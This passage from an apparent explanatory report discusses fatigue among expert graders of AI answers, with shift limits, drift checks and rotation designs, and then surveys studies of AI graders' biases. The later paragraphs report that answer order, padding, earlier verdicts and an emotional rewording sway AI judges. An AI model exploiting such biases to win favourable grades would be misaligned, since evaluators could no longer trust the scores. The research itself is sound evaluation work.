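A reasonable starting point is six hours a day in three two-hour sessions, the pattern that worked best for the speaking-test raters studied by Ling and colleagues. Experts should work in the daytime and be paid by the hour, so that they don't earn more by rushing. The table shows what each further measure would cost in the invented project with 50 experts.

| Measure | Purpose | Cost |
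|---|---|---|
| Random order | Separates drift from case mix | No expert time |
| Balanced timing across models | Stops drift from favouring one model | No expert time, but all models' answers must be ready together |
| Known answers, early and late | Measure the rise in errors | 10% of gradings |
| Hidden repeats, early and late | Measure consistency where no right score exists | 5% of gradings |
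| Recorded breaks | Show how long each person has worked since resting | Almost nothing beyond the breaks themselves |
| Hard items early | Reduces errors | No expert time, but makes drift harder to measure |
| Limits on hours | Avoid labels that cost more than they are worth | Fewer hours from each expert |

The checks use 15% of the gradings, which is a lot when experts are scarce. The employer could run them at that rate for about three weeks, until the decline is clear or has turned out to be small, and then keep only a few to catch later changes.

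Random order balances the models on average, but in a small project one model may still end up with more late answers. The employer can prevent this by dividing the work into groups of four answers, one from each of four models, and rotating through the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Across these four orders, known as a Williams design, each model appears once in every position and, within the groups, comes right after each of the others once. In Li and Ding's simulations, such designs raised the chance of picking the best item by one to three percentage points in one setting and made no clear difference in another, so this step is optional.

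If a new model arrives after the others, graders should score some of the old answers again along with the new ones. When graders compare two answers side by side, timing is balanced automatically, but each model should appear on the left equally often, because even experienced judges at Bing preferred the page on the left slightly more often.

Putting hard items early could reduce errors if tiredness affects them most. Suppose error rates rise from the first half of a shift to the second, from 20% to 28% on hard items and from 5% to 6% on easy ones. A grader with 20 of each would make 5.9 errors on average if both kinds were spread evenly over the shift, and 5.2 if she did all the hard ones first. But starting with the hard items may also tire her faster, and early and late scores would no longer be comparable. A compromise is to sort the items by difficulty, shuffle them within each level,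 and spread some medium items over the whole shift to measure drift. The shift should start with a few easy items so that she can warm up.

The evidence that breaks help is weak, but a break needs to help only a little to make up for the lost grading time. A ten-minute break in two paid hours leaves 110 minutes of grading. If the break lowers the error rate in those 110 minutes from 14% to 12%, the session yields about 2% more information than two hours without a break. The employer could test whether breaks help this much by randomizing their timing. Until it has results, graders should take breaks when they want to.

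Limits on hours should depend on how much accuracy measurably declines and on the price of the alternative. With the training costs above, the employer would end the shift when the average error rate reached about 14%, and sooner if long days made people worse the next morning. A more elaborate system could assign each item based on how tired the graders are. In simulations, *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* found fewer errors when annotators were selected using their past accuracy, mood and fatigue, but it assumed that fatigue lowers performance by 2% or 4%.

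### Should machines judge because people tire?

Some writers argue that machines should do more of the judging because people get tired. Chatziathanasiou found this argument in scholarly articles, policy papers and opinion pieces about AI in law, often with the hungry Israeli judges as the main example. The economist Jennifer Doleac used this example to answer the worry that algorithms are biased. The reasoning is that a machine is unlikely to do worse than judges whose hunger leads them to keep people in prison.

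Chatziathanasiou objects that the evidence about hungry judges is weak, and calls using it to argue for algorithms "problem gerrymandering", or describing a problem selectively so that a favoured remedy seems necessary. If Israel had handed parole decisions to an algorithm because of the study, it would have accepted new risks without fixing a proven problem. Such software can disadvantage some groups through data that correlate with race, companies may keep its workings secret, and judges may trust it too much even after a warning. Chatziathanasiou accepts that automated aids may be useful and that human bias could still justify them.

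Approvals also fell in the newer Israeli files, which weakens the first part of this objection. But even a real decline doesn't show that a machine would do better. If an expert is wrong 10% of the time in the morning and 14% late in the day, a machine that is wrong 16% of the time is worse at both times. Comparing their accuracy requires having both judge the same cases.

AI graders don't get tired, but irrelevant features of an answer can still change their verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI graders with about 541,000 judgements. Some were barely affected by the order of the answers. The most biased, Qwen 3 8B, chose the answer in its favoured position 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. It also gave almost identical verdicts when asked again, so consistency is poor evidence that a grader is right.

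The order in which answers appear affects newer models much less. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with two from 2024. Swapping the answers changed at most 6% of the 2026 models' verdicts, beyond those that changed when the researchers repeated the question unaltered. For the 2024 models, the figures were 21% and 37%. But order still affected all eight "typed decision models" in the study, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text, and it changed 24% of verdicts in one of them. These models cost far less, so companies may well use them for large volumes of grading.

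The results also depend on the task. Norman and colleagues found little order bias in Claude Haiku 4.5, while *BayesJudge* (2026) found that the same model strongly preferred whichever summary came second. Long answers, which take experts the most time to grade, may be especially hard for models to judge consistently. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset when the order changed.

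Norman and colleagues found almost no link between an answer's length and the verdict. But in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), when people called a pair a tie and the AI did not, the AI chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five 2026 models they tested chose against the better answer too often when it contained padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. Perhaps AI graders favor extra detail but penalize obvious filler.

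Earlier verdicts can influence an AI too. Li and Ding had Gemini 2.5 Flash accept or reject 30 research proposals in one batch, and repeated this with 200 random orders. It accepted 66.6% of proposals that followed an acceptance and 73.0% of those that followed a rejection. That 6.4-point gap is about twice the largest one Chen and colleagues found among American asylum judges.

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested 12 AI models and reports that a run of similar verdicts moved the next one by about five percentage points, and that the effect was the same after five verdicts as after 50. The direction is unclear because Temkit describes a move towards the earlier verdicts, but the reported average is negative, which by the paper's formula would mean a move away from them. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) also found that marks changed when an AI graded students' work in one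 continuing chat.

These order effects are easier to remove from a machine than from a person. The employer can have each answer graded in a new conversation, and can run each comparison in both orders and average the results. Other biases are harder to remove. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and tone also swayed the 2026 language models. The two kinds of model tended to change their verdicts on the same questions, so adding more AI graders would not average out these errors, just as adding more people doesn't remove a drift they all share.

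An imperfect AI grader could still help to detect drift in experts' scores. If it scores every answer with the same version and settings, its biases are the same for early and late answers. The employer can then check whether the experts' scores rise relative to the AI's during a shift. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the AI's scores roughly halves the number of answers needed to detect a two-point change, from about 2,450 to 1,250 per period. The AI should score all the answers in one batch, because companies sometimes update their models without notice.

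AI graders could also handle the clear cases and leave the close ones to experts. In most of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, irrelevant changes reversed 30% of the verdicts that a typed decision model gave with a probability below 60%, but only 3% of those above 90%. A change of tone could reverse even confident verdicts, so experts would still need to check a random sample of them. The experts' shifts would then consist mostly of close calls. Shift limits based on an ordinary mix of answers might be too long for this work, so the employer would have to measure the decline again.
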